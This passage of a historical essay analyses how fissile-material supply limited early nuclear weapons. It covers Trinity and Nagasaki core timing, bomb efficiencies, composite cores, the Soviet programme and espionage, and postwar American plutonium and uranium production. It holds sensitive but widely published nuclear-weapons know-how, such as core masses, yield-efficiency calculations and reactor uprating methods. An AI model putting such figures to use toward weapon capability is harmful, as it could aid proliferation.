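| Nagasaki | 27 June | 10 July | 25 July | 15 days |
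| Third bomb | 1 August | 14 August | 12 or 13 August (planned) | none |

This assumes that every gram went into a core, but some plutonium was lost in processing or tied up in tests. Atomic Archive's *Countdown* implies that Los Alamos did not receive enough plutonium until 29 June. This may mean enough for two cores, which would agree with Wellerstein's figures. But if it means enough for Trinity alone, half the plutonium was unavailable, and the core would have been finished 13 days after the delivery, around 12 July, with no time to spare.

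The third core makes such a large reserve unlikely. Los Alamos had received 22.1 kg of plutonium by 8 August, and three cores took about 18.6 kg. If the third core was to leave on 12 or 13 August, no more than about 3.5 kg can have been missing or tied up by then. If that amount had been unavailable all summer, the Trinity core would still have been ready about ten days before it left, but the Nagasaki core only about two days before. Plutonium supply therefore probably did not delay Trinity, but it may have come close to delaying the Nagasaki bomb.

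The bombing of Nagasaki also depended on Trinity. Bainbridge recalls that nobody was content to try an implosion bomb for the first time over enemy territory, where a failure could hand Japan the plutonium. A courier signed for the second core nine days after the test. The bomb's outer cases reached Tinian on 2 August, and the planners set the attack for 11 August, though it took place on 9 August. More plutonium in July would not have brought the cases to Tinian any sooner. An earlier Trinity might have, but if the schedule had moved up by more than about two weeks, the second core would not have been ready in time.

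Trinity's success also explains why the Nagasaki bombing came earlier than Groves had forecast in April. He had reserved time for a second test by 1 August, which would have used the second core. If the first test had failed, the first implosion bomb dropped on Japan would have needed the third core and would not have been dropped before the second half of August, roughly when Groves had told Stimson to expect it.

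The third bomb, due for use after 17 or 18 August, lacked only plutonium, so the months Hanford lost to xenon in its first reactor probably mattered more to this bomb than to Trinity. From 1 to 22 August, Los Alamos received about 3 kg of plutonium a week, enough for one core every two weeks. Groves had promised a bomb every ten days in April.

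## Better weapon design as a substitute for material

In August 1945 Los Alamos was waiting for enough plutonium for its third bomb. A design that needed less plutonium would have shortened the wait, so better design could in principle replace some factory output. The two bombs dropped on Japan give a first measure of how much, because one used its fissile material far more efficiently than the other.

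### Yield per kilogram

A bomb's yield is the energy it releases, stated as the weight of TNT that would release as much. One kilogram of plutonium-239 contains about 2.5 × 10²⁴ atoms. If every one of them split, the yield would be 18.2 kilotons, or 18,200 tons of TNT, according to Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*. A bomb's efficiency, the share of its fissile material that actually fissions, is therefore:

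*efficiency = yield in kilotons / (18.2 × kilograms of plutonium)*

For uranium-235 the constant is slightly lower, about 17.7.

| | Hiroshima | Trinity | Nagasaki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal in the bomb | 64 kg of enriched uranium | 6 kg of plutonium | 6.2 kg of plutonium |
| Yield | 15 kilotons | 24.8 kilotons | 21 kilotons |
| Metal that fissioned | 0.85 kg | 1.4 kg | 1.2 kg |
| Efficiency | 1.3% | 23% | 19% |
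| Yield per kilogram | 0.23 kilotons | 4.1 kilotons | 3.4 kilotons |

The Hiroshima yield comes from Wikipedia's *Little Boy*, and the Nagasaki yield is the usual estimate. Counting only the uranium-235 in the Hiroshima bomb raises its efficiency to 1.7%. The figures for plutonium are somewhat too high, because uranium around the core also fissioned and added to the yield. Even so, a kilogram of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb yielded roughly 15 times as much energy as a kilogram of enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb.

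The Trinity yield took 75 years to settle. In 1945 chemists estimated it from the debris by comparing the fission products with the leftover plutonium. This method works only if a sample contains the two in the same proportions as the fireball did, and most fission products condense differently from plutonium. Two radioactive isotopes of zirconium behave much like plutonium, but they decay too quickly to be measured again later. The chemists arrived at about 18 kilotons, with an uncertainty of about 20%. The zirconium decayed into stable molybdenum, which stayed trapped in the glass that the explosion made from desert sand. Selby and colleagues measured this molybdenum in 13 pieces of the glass, where it changes the natural proportions of molybdenum isotopes by only a few hundredths of a per cent, and obtained 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2. With the 1945 figure, Trinity's efficiency would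 be 16%, still about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

Yield per kilogram slightly overstates the military advantage. The area a blast destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the yield, so by area the Nagasaki bomb did about 13 times as much damage per kilogram as the Hiroshima bomb.

The gun-type bomb needed a lot of fissile material, but it was almost certain to work. Carr calls it "terribly inefficient" and notes that Los Alamos had tested every component and thought failure extremely unlikely. He quotes a memorandum by the physicist Norman Ramsey, who expected gun-type bombs to be available so rarely that their military effect would probably be small.

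### Less metal, earlier dates

In April 1945 Groves expected a gun-type bomb about every sixty days after the second, compared with every ten days for implosion bombs. Producing 64 kg of enriched uranium for a bomb every sixty days requires 1.07 kg a day, and Oak Ridge shipped about 1.2 kg a day that autumn. The interval between gun-type bombs was therefore little more than the time needed to produce the uranium for each one.

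In the eight weeks to mid-July, Oak Ridge shipped about 340 grams of enriched uranium a day. A gun-type bomb that needed 10% less uranium would have saved 6.4 kg, or 19 days of shipments. The rest of the weapon was ready in May, so the bomb could have been ready 19 days sooner. To gain the same time without changing the design, Oak Ridge would have had to ship 11% more uranium from the start.

If the bomb had needed only half as much uranium, the required 32 kg would have been ready by 25 March. But a saving that large required implosion, and Los Alamos did not test a complete implosion until 14 July, so the uranium would have sat in storage for more than three months. A design that used less uranium could not have sped up the uranium bomb before Trinity, because that design was unfinished.

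### The composite core

Implosion could also use a composite core of uranium and plutonium, so each bomb would need less plutonium, the scarcer of the two.

After Trinity, Oppenheimer proposed converting the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb into implosion cores. In a reply to a reader of *The Hiroshima Phone Call (1945)*, Wellerstein (2012) writes that this would have produced quite a few more bombs, and that Groves refused because of the time it would take. The gun-type bomb was then about two weeks from ready, and converting its uranium would have meant giving up the weapon the laboratory trusted most.

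The other proposal was to use composite cores in later bombs. On 24 July Groves told Marshall that raising output to seven bombs in December depended on this change, which he called "thoroughly sound" and easy to produce. On 30 July he still forecast seven bombs in December, but said that composite cores would increase the number of bombs only slightly by mid-October. They would also set production back ten days at first, which the project would make up in about a month. If Marshall decided before 1 August, there would probably be no delay. Groves advised waiting until the effects of the existing bombs were known, since new designs could always cause difficulties.

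Mixing uranium and plutonium probably no longer saved much, because Groves now planned to use uranium in implosion bombs anyway. His July forecast included one all-uranium implosion bomb in September, with about two-thirds of the power of the Trinity device, and another weaker bomb in October. He expected this type to reach full strength in November.

The design under discussion in July used much less fissile material than a gun-type bomb. It needed about half as much plutonium as the Nagasaki bomb, and about twice as much uranium as plutonium. The next table applies those proportions to Wellerstein's production figures, excluding the metal used in the three explosions. It counts only whole bombs and ignores the time needed to ship the metal and make the cores.

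| End of month, 1945 | Nagasaki-type bombs | Gun-type bombs | Both types together | Composite bombs instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 5 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| October | 8 | 1 | 9 | 16 |
| November | 11 | 2 | 13 | 22 |
| December | 14 | 3 | 17 | 28 |

The change of design would have allowed 11 extra bombs by the end of the year. Making those 11 from plutonium alone would have taken another 68 kg, more than three months of Hanford's best output. The proposed proportions also suited the supply very well, since at the end of December the project had about 193 kg of enriched uranium left and 90 kg of plutonium, a ratio of a little over two to one.

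Groves's caution did no harm in the end. Two bombs were already due within days, and composite cores could not have made either ready sooner. They would have increased the number of bombs from the autumn onwards, but Japan surrendered in mid-August.

### Sandstone

Composite cores, which combined uranium and plutonium, entered the American stockpile in 1946. By January 1948 they made up 41 of the country's 50 cores, although nobody had yet exploded one. The five nuclear explosions up to then had used uranium or plutonium alone, and the two at Bikini Atoll in 1946 had repeated the Nagasaki design to measure its effects on ships.

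The next tests were of the weapon designs themselves. According to Los Alamos's history page *Operation SANDSTONE*, designs that promised to use fissile material more efficiently were left on paper during the war because the laboratory preferred simpler models. By 1947 the United States had decided to base its defence on atomic weapons and was having trouble producing enough material. In the spring of 1948 it exploded three improved devices at Enewetak, another Pacific atoll, with yields of 37, 49 and 18 kilotons. The official report by Berkhouse, Davis and colleagues (1983) gives their purpose as proof-testing improved weapons.

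The first of the three, X-Ray, had a composite core of plutonium and uranium. Historians estimate that it contained about two-fifths as much plutonium as the Nagasaki bomb, but about a fifth more total fissile metal. On those figures, it yielded over four times as much per kilogram of plutonium, but only about one and a half times as much per kilogram of fissile metal. Most of the saving came from replacing plutonium with uranium, which Oak Ridge was by then producing in far larger quantities than Hanford was producing plutonium. The second device used only uranium and gave the largest yield, but specialists regarded it as an inefficient use of the metal.

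The results made the wartime designs obsolete, and the United States stopped making the old cores even before the third test. Its stockpile grew from 56 bombs in June 1948 to 169 a year later. Better design cannot account for all of that growth, because fissile material output was also rising. Before the tests, fissile material had not been the only limit on the stockpile. In mid-1947 the country apparently had only 13 finished bombs, although Hanford had separated enough plutonium for about 44 of the Nagasaki type, not counting the plutonium used in the four already exploded.

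### How far design can go

The energy released by fission sets a minimum amount of material for any design. At 18.2 kilotons per kilogram, a yield of 21 kilotons requires at least 1.2 kg of plutonium, about a fifth of the amount in the Nagasaki bomb. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 75 times the minimum for its yield. Moving from the gun design to implosion therefore captured most of the possible saving.

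In practice they could not get close to that minimum, because a bomb also needs a critical mass. Compressing the metal more lowers the critical mass but does not eliminate it.

### What a test cost

The laboratory's scientists could calculate an improvement without being sure of it. In April 1945 Groves expected the implosion bomb to yield between 4 and 6 kilotons, and he described the gun-type bomb as the more powerful of the two. Trinity yielded at least four times his forecast, so each kilogram of Hanford's plutonium released far more energy than he had planned on. Some of the scientists had also underestimated the yield. Carr reports that Ramsey supposedly bet at one point on a yield of zero.

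A test settled such doubts, but it used up a bomb's worth of metal. The Trinity core took more than a third of all the plutonium that Los Alamos had received by 11 July. For Sandstone the laboratory shipped six cores to the Pacific, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the project, allowed it to explode only three. The government stockpiled untested composite cores, so it did not insist on a test for every change. But those cores used an implosion system that had already worked, whereas before Trinity nobody had exploded an implosion bomb.

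Fear of wasting a core led to Jumbo, a steel vessel at the Trinity site. Morgan (2021), in *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels*, traces it to early 1944, when plutonium was extremely rare and the laboratory doubted that implosion would work. If the explosives went off without a nuclear explosion, they would scatter the core across the desert. To make the core recoverable, the team considered firing the device in an underground concrete chamber, in a heap of sand, surrounded by water, or inside a steel vessel. Small-scale trials with water went well, and in one the team recovered 86% of the cobalt used in place of plutonium.

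The vessel was harder to make than its planners had hoped. Oppenheimer cancelled a first version, a huge cast-steel sphere, in June 1944 because the manufacturers doubted they could cast and weld it. Babcock & Wilcox, a company that made boilers for ships, then built a welded cylinder. The cylinder needed 200 tons of steel plate that shipyards also wanted, and Groves had to intervene to get it. A subcontractor needed three attempts to forge one part.

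Jumbo also took up the time of people the laboratory needed elsewhere. Kistiakowsky, Bethe, John von Neumann and Bainbridge all worked on predicting what the explosion would do to the vessel. A shortage of fissile material can therefore take up scientists' time, even though their work can also relieve it. Bainbridge later described Jumbo, in a remark quoted by Carr, as "the physical manifestation of the lowest point in the Laboratory's hopes".

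By March 1945 the laboratory had decided to fire the bomb in the open rather than inside Jumbo, because plutonium was becoming less scarce and the vessel would have hidden the explosion from the cameras. The laboratory still had Jumbo hauled 30 miles across the desert and stood it upright 800 yards from the bomb to see what would happen. The explosion wrecked the steel tower around the vessel but left the vessel intact.

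### Design work needed metal too

Los Alamos could not design weapons far ahead of its supply of fissile material. In 1941 the cyclotron at Berkeley, a particle accelerator, had made 28 micrograms of plutonium, enough to show that the new element would fission. But Los Alamos found the plutonium-240 that ruled out a plutonium gun only after the first reactor sample arrived in April 1944, and it had only a calculated critical mass for the implosion core until the tests of June 1945.

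## The Soviet bomb: a test with the design already known

The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American implosion bomb in 1945, but did not explode its own copy until 29 August 1949. Its project is a rough natural experiment, because its engineers had the design but still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. *Stalin and the Bomb* (Holloway, 2008) tells this history using interviews with participants and newly opened archives. Russian records published since then give more precise dates for many of the steps.

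### What the spies supplied

Soviet physicists had already done good work on fission. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated a critical mass of 10 kg for a uranium bomb, the same figure as in the British report of that year. The German invasion in June stopped their research. That autumn John Cairncross, a British official who spied for Moscow, passed on the British report. Nobody acted on it, because German troops were approaching Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap.

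Spies supplied more useful information about production in March 1943. Soviet physicists had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator and concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium. Ord writes that once they learned the Americans and British were using natural uranium, they almost immediately thought of the better arrangement, lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator. They also learned that a reactor would make plutonium for a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, sources in Britain supplied most of Moscow's information about the Manhattan Project for a couple of years.

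Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British programme, moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. He told the Soviet Union about the spontaneous fission that had ruled out a plutonium gun. Soviet physicists could not have measured it because they had no plutonium. He also described the implosion bomb in detail. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Soviet Nuclear Weapons Program* (1997) dates this to June 1945, while Ord dates his fullest description to October.

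### A small laboratory until Hiroshima

Stalin ordered research on a uranium bomb on 28 September 1942, eleven days after the American army appointed Groves. The physicist Igor Kurchatov ran the work from a laboratory in Moscow that had fewer than 100 staff in the spring of 1945. That May, he and Beria asked for only about 400 more people. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), in an account of Holloway's research, reports that Soviet leaders were well informed about the American project by then but felt no urgency. Almost four years of espionage had therefore produced little, mainly because so few people were working on the bomb.

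On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the country's first priority and set up a directorate to build the plants. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. Kurchatov at first promised bombs in 1947. Holloway said in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Beria later had to tell Stalin they could not meet that date.

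### Uranium from Germany

Kurchatov had only seven tonnes of uranium oxide in May 1945. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) treats a radium mine in Central Asia as the beginning of the Soviet nuclear project, but the Soviet Union had not developed the uranium deposits there. When Stalin signed the August decree, nobody knew where most of the uranium would come from.

The first large supply of uranium came from Germany. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) describes how Khariton and the physicist Isaak Kikoin searched for it in the weeks after the German surrender. Company records in Berlin listed several hundred tonnes but not where it had gone. Under interrogation, a manager said it was in a town called Neustadt. Germany had about twenty towns of that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. The physicists found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in a leather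 tannery in the last of the ten. Another team found nearly 100 tonnes at a bombed factory in Oranienburg. In 1946 Kurchatov put the total from Germany at 300 tonnes of oxide and other compounds.

Even if all of this had been pure oxide, it would have contained only about 250 tonnes of uranium. The first experimental reactor took 46 tonnes and the first production reactor about 150. The German stock could therefore fill both reactors once, but could not refill the larger one, which needed new fuel after about 100 days. That fuel had to come from mines in Soviet-occupied Germany and Czechoslovakia.

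According to Khariton, Kurchatov believed that the German uranium had saved the Soviet project a year. The Americans had tried to keep German uranium from the Soviets. Their troops removed about 1,000 tonnes of oxide from territory due to pass to Soviet control, and Groves had the factory that made Germany's uranium metal bombed.

The oxide still had to become pure metal. Nikolaus Riehl, the chief scientist of the German company that had run the Oranienburg works, set up a plant near Moscow with equipment taken from Germany. His group read about a better purification process in Smyth's official American account and had it ready by June 1946. The plant also needed calcium to turn the uranium compounds into metal. The Soviet Union had no calcium factory, so aircraft brought calcium from Germany from November 1945 until September 1946. The CIA later estimated that the Germans had probably brought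 Soviet production of uranium metal forward by 6 to 12 months.

### The reactors

Kurchatov's experimental reactor, F-1, started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946, just over four years after Fermi's first pile. Reed writes that its design came from a Hanford pile through espionage, and according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the model was apparently Hanford's small test reactor. F-1 ran at only 10 watts at first, too little to produce plutonium for a bomb.

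The first production reactor, reactor A, was in the Urals. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 70,000 forced labourers built it. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov 2011) gives its design power as 100 megawatts, less than half that of a Hanford pile. The reactor sustained a chain reaction on 10 June 1948 and reached full power twelve days later.

That was about as fast as the third Hanford pile, whose operators already knew about xenon. Ord reports one way Soviet scientists learned about this problem. The first edition of the Smyth report mentioned a fission product that could poison a reactor, and the second edition omitted the sentence. Soviet readers compared the editions sentence by sentence and realized that the deleted sentence must be important.

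The aluminium liners of Reactor A's channels then corroded, uranium slugs swelled, and cooling water leaked into the graphite. After each leak the operators had to stop the reactor for up to ten hours and dry the graphite with air. In January 1949 they shut it down to replace every liner, and they restarted it on 26 March. Holloway recalled a closure of a year, but Diakov's dates rule that out. The next reactors had a leak detector on every channel, so operators could replace a liner without stopping the whole reactor.

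### Which step the test waited for

The next table counts months from the start of each country's full effort, taking Groves's appointment as the American starting point.

| Step | United States | Months | Soviet Union | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort begins | 17 September 1942 | 0 | 20 August 1945 | 0 |
| First chain reaction | 2 December 1942 | 2.5 | 25 December 1946 | 16 |
| First production reactor starts | 26 September 1944 | 24 | 10 June 1948 | 34 |
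| First test | 16 July 1945 | 34 | 29 August 1949 | 48 |

The Soviet project took 14 months longer than the American one, and almost all of that delay came before the first chain reaction. The comparison makes the Americans look faster at this stage than they were, because Fermi's group had been testing piles for years before Groves arrived. But Kurchatov had worked on his reactor's design since 1943 and could not build it without uranium. The Soviet project then took about four months less than the American one to get from the first chain reaction to the first production reactor, and five months more to get from starting that reactor to testing the bomb.

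A review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books calls the two intervals about the same. That is roughly right if the American effort is counted from Roosevelt's approval in January 1942, which makes it 42 months long.

During the last 14 months before the test, the reactor was probably the main obstacle only briefly. Reactor A made 16.5 kg of plutonium in 1948, more than two and a half times the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, so it had made enough for a test before its shutdown in January 1949. The operators discharged the first fuel after about 100 days and let it cool for 30 to 40 more. On that schedule, the chemists could have begun extracting plutonium around the start of November 1948. The first plutonium metal appeared on 16 April 1949, more than five months later. At Hanford, cooling and extraction together took 66 days. The chemical plant was either late or slow to work,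 and the bomb design did not show the Soviet chemists how to run it.

The test came another four and a half months after the first metal. Los Alamos took a little over five months from its first Hanford plutonium to Trinity, but it had to finish the implosion design in that time. The Soviet metalworkers may have spent much of the interval accumulating enough metal for a core. Khariton's weapon laboratory, which opened in the spring of 1946, may also have needed the time, since its staff could not be sure Fuchs's description was reliable and had to check everything in it. The evidence that plutonium was the binding constraint is therefore strong up to April 1949 and weaker after that.

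The uranium route shows more clearly that material was the obstacle. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that if the Soviet Union had had highly enriched uranium earlier, its first bomb would have been a gun-type weapon. It had none until 1951. According to Oleynikov, Soviet intelligence had very detailed information on gaseous diffusion, including blueprints of the Oak Ridge plant. But when the first Soviet diffusion plant started up in 1948, with 6,200 machines, operators fed in uranium hexafluoride and no product came out. The compressor bearings failed because they had no room to expand as they warmed up. Moisture turned the gas into a powder that stuck to the inside surfaces. Engineers had to enclose the workshops and supply them with dried air.

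The second Soviet production reactor gives a rough estimate of the minimum build time. It started up in April 1950, 18 months after the government decided to build it, even though its builders had experience and a reactor already running. If engineers had had uranium and a finished reactor design in August 1945, and had then matched the ten months the Americans took from reactor to test, they could have tested a bomb around December 1947, close to Kurchatov's original promise. By this estimate, about 20 of the 48 months went to finding uranium, setting up supporting industries and correcting faults in the plants. Some of this work would have taken time even with perfect knowledge.

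### What espionage saved

Ord reports that historians often estimate a saving of one to two years. Richard Rhodes, who wrote histories of both the American and the Soviet bombs, estimates two, mainly because Soviet physicists learned about the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of in August 1945, when the Smyth report came out. But Kurchatov could not make full use of those 29 months because he had only a couple of tonnes of uranium in 1943, and F-1 needed 46. The early knowledge let him plan and probably sharpened the search for uranium, but it seems unlikely to have saved two years on its own.

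The stolen bomb design saved time only if the plutonium would otherwise have been ready before a working implosion bomb. That depends on when Soviet physicists would have discovered the plutonium-240 problem. If they had discovered it only with the first plutonium metal in April 1949, and had then taken the twelve months that Los Alamos took, they would have tested a bomb in the spring of 1950, about eight months later than they did. Twelve months is optimistic, since Los Alamos had more specialists. But the F-1 reactor later ran at 24 kilowatts, enough to make a gram of plutonium in about seven weeks. They might have discovered the problem a year or more earlier in a sample from F-1, and then the theft would have saved much less time.

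Historians also disagree because the Soviet project hid its sources from its own scientists. Kurchatov presented stolen ideas as his own at seminars and gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Many colleagues learned only decades later where the ideas had come from. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* notes that official accounts in Russia had long credited only Soviet physicists and good organisation. Holloway takes a middle position, arguing that Soviet physicists were able to use the intelligence and could have built a bomb without it, though more slowly.

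Historians are also still identifying spies. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes had identified a man named Seborer, and that the American government had not yet released the files on his work. The estimates could change depending on what he passed on and whether Moscow already had it.

The estimated time savings overlap, so they cannot simply be added. Kurchatov's estimate of a year for the German uranium, the CIA's 6 to 12 months for the metal and the one or two years for espionage add up to two and a half to four years. But Riehl's plant would have had little to process without the German oxide, and the reactor design would have been of little use without the oxide and the plant. Losing all three might have delayed the bomb by not much more than losing the most important one.

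### How far the comparison holds

The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and destroyed much of the country's industry. Some of the four years was therefore due to shortages that a richer country would not have had, such as the lack of calcium, which was flown in from Germany. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the atomic project in 1951, about five times the Manhattan Project's peak. About half were looking for uranium or mining it, work the Americans had largely avoided because they had the Congo ore.

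Forced labour, by contrast, may have sped up the building of reactor A, because Soviet prisoners, unlike the Manhattan Project's workers, could not leave. Those who mined uranium often remained prisoners after completing their sentences. However, forced labour could not have supplied the skilled operators that the chemical and diffusion plants needed.

Distrust made the stolen knowledge less useful than knowledge the scientists had gained themselves. When a scientist showed Beria a piece of plutonium, Beria asked how he could know that it was plutonium. Beria also insisted on a copy of the American bomb and rejected improvements that his designers wanted. The designers used some of these improvements in the second Soviet bomb, which yielded 38 kilotons in September 1951, compared with 22 for the first. Copying lowered the risk of a failed test and probably saved time. But if the copy needed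 about 6 kg of plutonium, as the Nagasaki bomb did, copying also removed any chance of an earlier test with less plutonium.

Hiroshima gave the Soviet Union an advantage that did not depend on spies, because everyone now knew that a bomb would work. Stalin could commit a ruined economy to building one without fearing that the effort would be wasted, an assurance Roosevelt's advisers did not have in 1942. The Soviet Union still pursued several production methods at once, as the Americans had. Its leaders knew that each method had worked in America, but they could not know which one Soviet factories would manage first.

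## American production after the war

Soviet engineers had to build their first plants largely from stolen descriptions, while the Americans had working plants and trained operators after August 1945. Within a few years they also had far more money than Groves had spent. American output over the next two decades gives some idea of how much experience and money could increase production once the processes were known.

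### Uranium rises and plutonium falls

By the spring of 1946 Oak Ridge was shipping about 70 kg of highly enriched uranium a month, more than the Hiroshima bomb had contained. According to Wellerstein, the plutonium separated at Hanford fell from 21.5 kg in November 1945 to about 9 kg a month in early 1947. By the end of 1946 the United States had made 1,096 kg of highly enriched uranium and 269 kg of plutonium, so weapon designers had a strong reason to combine the two metals in composite cores.

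One cause of Hanford's decline was damage to the graphite. Neutrons knock carbon atoms out of place, and by late 1945 the blocks had swollen enough to bend the tubes that held the slugs. Gerber (1996), in *The Plutonium Production Story at the Hanford Site*, writes that managers shut the B reactor on 15 March 1946 because they feared for the reactors' lifespan. Her earlier *Legend and Legacy* (Gerber, 1992) puts the closure in December. The March date fits the output figures better, since Hanford separated 16.8 kg in May and only 9.8 kg in September. Managers wanted to preserve the reactor as a future source of polonium-210, which the bombs of that time needed to start the chain reaction.

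The other cause was policy. Groves recalled that he had no national policy to follow after the war, and the project lowered the power of the other two reactors to save money. Hanford's contractors cut their staff from 10,000 to 5,000 between September 1945 and December 1946. The fall in output was therefore partly deliberate, but the figures do not show how much of it was due to the swelling.

The graphite proved repairable. Managers decided in 1947 to restart the B reactor in 1948. By 1950 experiments had shown that adding carbon dioxide to the helium around the graphite reduced the swelling. Carbon dioxide carries heat away less well than helium, so the graphite ran hotter and the displaced atoms could move back into place.

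General Electric, which took over Hanford from DuPont in September 1946, made the recovery look like rapid learning by comparing it with a poor year. Hanford Works' *Four years at Hanford* (1951) gives the plutonium production rate at the end of 1950 as 299% of the 1946 rate, with 67% more reactors, which implies 79% more plutonium per reactor. If the 1946 rate is the average for that year, about 14 kg a month, the rate at the end of 1950 was about 42 kg a month. That is nearly twice the output of November 1945, the best month of that year, but it came from five reactors instead of three, so each reactor was making only about a sixth more.

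### The expansion of the 1950s

In the spring of 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission decided to build two more reactors at Hanford. The Soviet test of 1949 and the Korean War, which began in June 1950, led to a much larger programme. At Hanford the Commission added a sixth reactor, C, and then two very large ones, KE and KW. At Savannah River in South Carolina it built five more reactors, which used heavy water instead of graphite. It also added three diffusion buildings at Oak Ridge and two new diffusion plants, at Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio.

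Annual uranium figures come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium*, which covers all uranium containing more than 20% uranium-235. The next table starts in 1947 because the 1945 and 1946 totals appear to include some uranium twice, once when it left K-25 and again after the calutrons enriched it further.

| Year | Highly enriched uranium | Uranium-235 in it | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
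| 1947 | 1.9 tonnes | 1.7 tonnes | Oak Ridge, including the last calutrons |
| 1950 | 2.1 tonnes | 1.7 tonnes | Oak Ridge |
| 1952 | 4.3 tonnes | 3.9 tonnes | Paducah starts |
| 1954 | 15.7 tonnes | 13.9 tonnes | First Portsmouth building starts |
| 1956 | 60.1 tonnes | 41.0 tonnes | Portsmouth complete |
| 1959 | 101.9 tonnes | 74.0 tonnes | Largest output by weight |
| 1961 | 88.6 tonnes | 77.3 tonnes | Largest output of uranium-235 |
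| 1964 | 64.6 tonnes | 54.2 tonnes | Production for weapons ends |
| 1965 | 21.4 tonnes | 19.1 tonnes | Portsmouth only |

In 1956, its first year of making highly enriched uranium, Portsmouth produced about as much uranium-235 as the Oak Ridge diffusion plant had from 1945 to 1952. From 1945 to 1996 the United States made 1,045 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, about 70% of it between 1956 and 1964.

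Paducah made no highly enriched uranium. It normally enriched uranium to no more than 2% and sent it to Oak Ridge and Portsmouth. But nearly half the separative work needed to make bomb-grade uranium is done by the time the uranium reaches 2%, so Paducah did a large part of the work credited to those two plants in the accounts. The Commission had planned Paducah from the start to feed another plant, a role S-50 was given only late in the war.

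The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions* reports that Hanford produced 67.4 tonnes of plutonium and Savannah River 36.1 tonnes. The Hanford figure is well supported, since Westinghouse Hanford's *Plutonium and tritium produced in the Hanford Site production reactors* checked it against the heat the reactors had generated. According to the department's *Plutonium*, the government still held 99.5 tonnes in 1994, roughly a thousand times Hanford's entire output to the end of 1945, which was about 102 kg.

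### How long a new plant took to build

If wartime builders had lost much time to ignorance, later plants of known design should have gone up faster.

| Plant | Starting point | First operation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| B reactor | Groves's order to DuPont, December 1942 | September 1944 | 22 months |
| H reactor | Expansion announced, August 1947 | October 1949 | 26 months |
| DR reactor | Expansion announced, August 1947 | October 1950 | 38 months |
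| K-25 | Work on the main site, October 1943 | February 1945 | 16 months |
| K-27 | Ground broken, April 1945 | December 1945 | 8 months |
| Portsmouth | Construction begins, 1952 | September 1954 | 20 months or more |

Only K-27, a copy of part of K-25, was clearly faster. The H reactor took four months longer than the B reactor, although it closely resembled the wartime reactors. The Commission began building Paducah in 1951, and the plant was producing in 1952, before construction was finished.

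These intervals suggest that most of the wartime construction period was build time. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the builders of 1947 had no deadline like Groves's and no priority for labour and materials. Cost comparisons are also inconclusive. Gerber puts the 1947–49 expansion at $350 million and the construction of wartime Hanford at $230 million, but the Manhattan Project's own accounts classed about $339 million of Hanford's spending as plant, and prices had risen since the war.

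The K reactors added more design power per month of construction than the B reactor had, about 75 megawatts compared with 23. Each K reactor had a design power of 1,800 megawatts, about seven times that of the B reactor, and took about two years to build, compared with 11 months of construction for the B reactor.

### More reactors, better reactors and the same reactors run harder

The three wartime reactors had a combined design power of 750 megawatts. By the early 1960s, the 13 reactors operating at Hanford and Savannah River could reach about 33,600 megawatts, or 45 times as much. This growth can be divided into three parts using the design and achieved powers in the Department of Energy's plutonium account.

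| Step | Combined power | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Three wartime reactors at design power | 750 megawatts | – |
| Ten more reactors, if all had been copies of B | 3,250 megawatts | 4.3 times |
| The same ten at the power their designers intended | 8,150 megawatts | 2.5 times |
| All 13 at the power they reached by the early 1960s | 33,600 megawatts | 4.1 times |

The table uses 500 megawatts for each Savannah River reactor, but the designs were for "less than 500 megawatts", so the third step is slightly too large and the last slightly too small. The table leaves out Hanford's ninth reactor, N, which did not start until December 1963. Power is an imperfect guide to plutonium production because the reactors stopped for repairs and made some tritium instead of plutonium.

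Raising the power of the existing reactors mattered about as much as adding ten more. The power of the B, D and F reactors rose from 250 megawatts each to between 2,040 and 2,210 megawatts, more than eight times their design power. Together they gained about 5,700 megawatts, more than the combined design power of the five reactors the Commission added at Hanford by 1955.

### How the wartime reactors reached eight times their design power

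Soon after the war, operators rearranged the neutron absorbers to spread the reaction more evenly between the middle of each reactor and its edges. In April 1949 they began a test programme to raise the D reactor's power to 330 megawatts.

Operators could raise the power further by adding slugs of slightly enriched uranium, but removing the extra heat was hard. Gerber reports that Hanford's reactors of this type used 35,000 to 105,000 gallons of river water a minute. At 250 megawatts, a flow of 35,000 gallons a minute warms by about 27 °C. At 2,200 megawatts, even 105,000 gallons a minute would warm by nearly 80 °C, bringing the water close to its normal boiling point. Operators feared that steam would form in a tube, block the flow and cause the slugs inside to melt.

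Engineers therefore rebuilt much of the system around the graphite. From 1954 they installed larger pumps, pipes and filters, and by late 1956 the three wartime reactors were running at 800 megawatts. In 1958 Hanford began production-scale tests of slugs with a hole through the middle, so that water could cool them from inside as well as outside. Slugs with small supports let more water pass, and tubes of a zirconium alloy gradually replaced the aluminium ones. These changes raised power above 2,000 megawatts.

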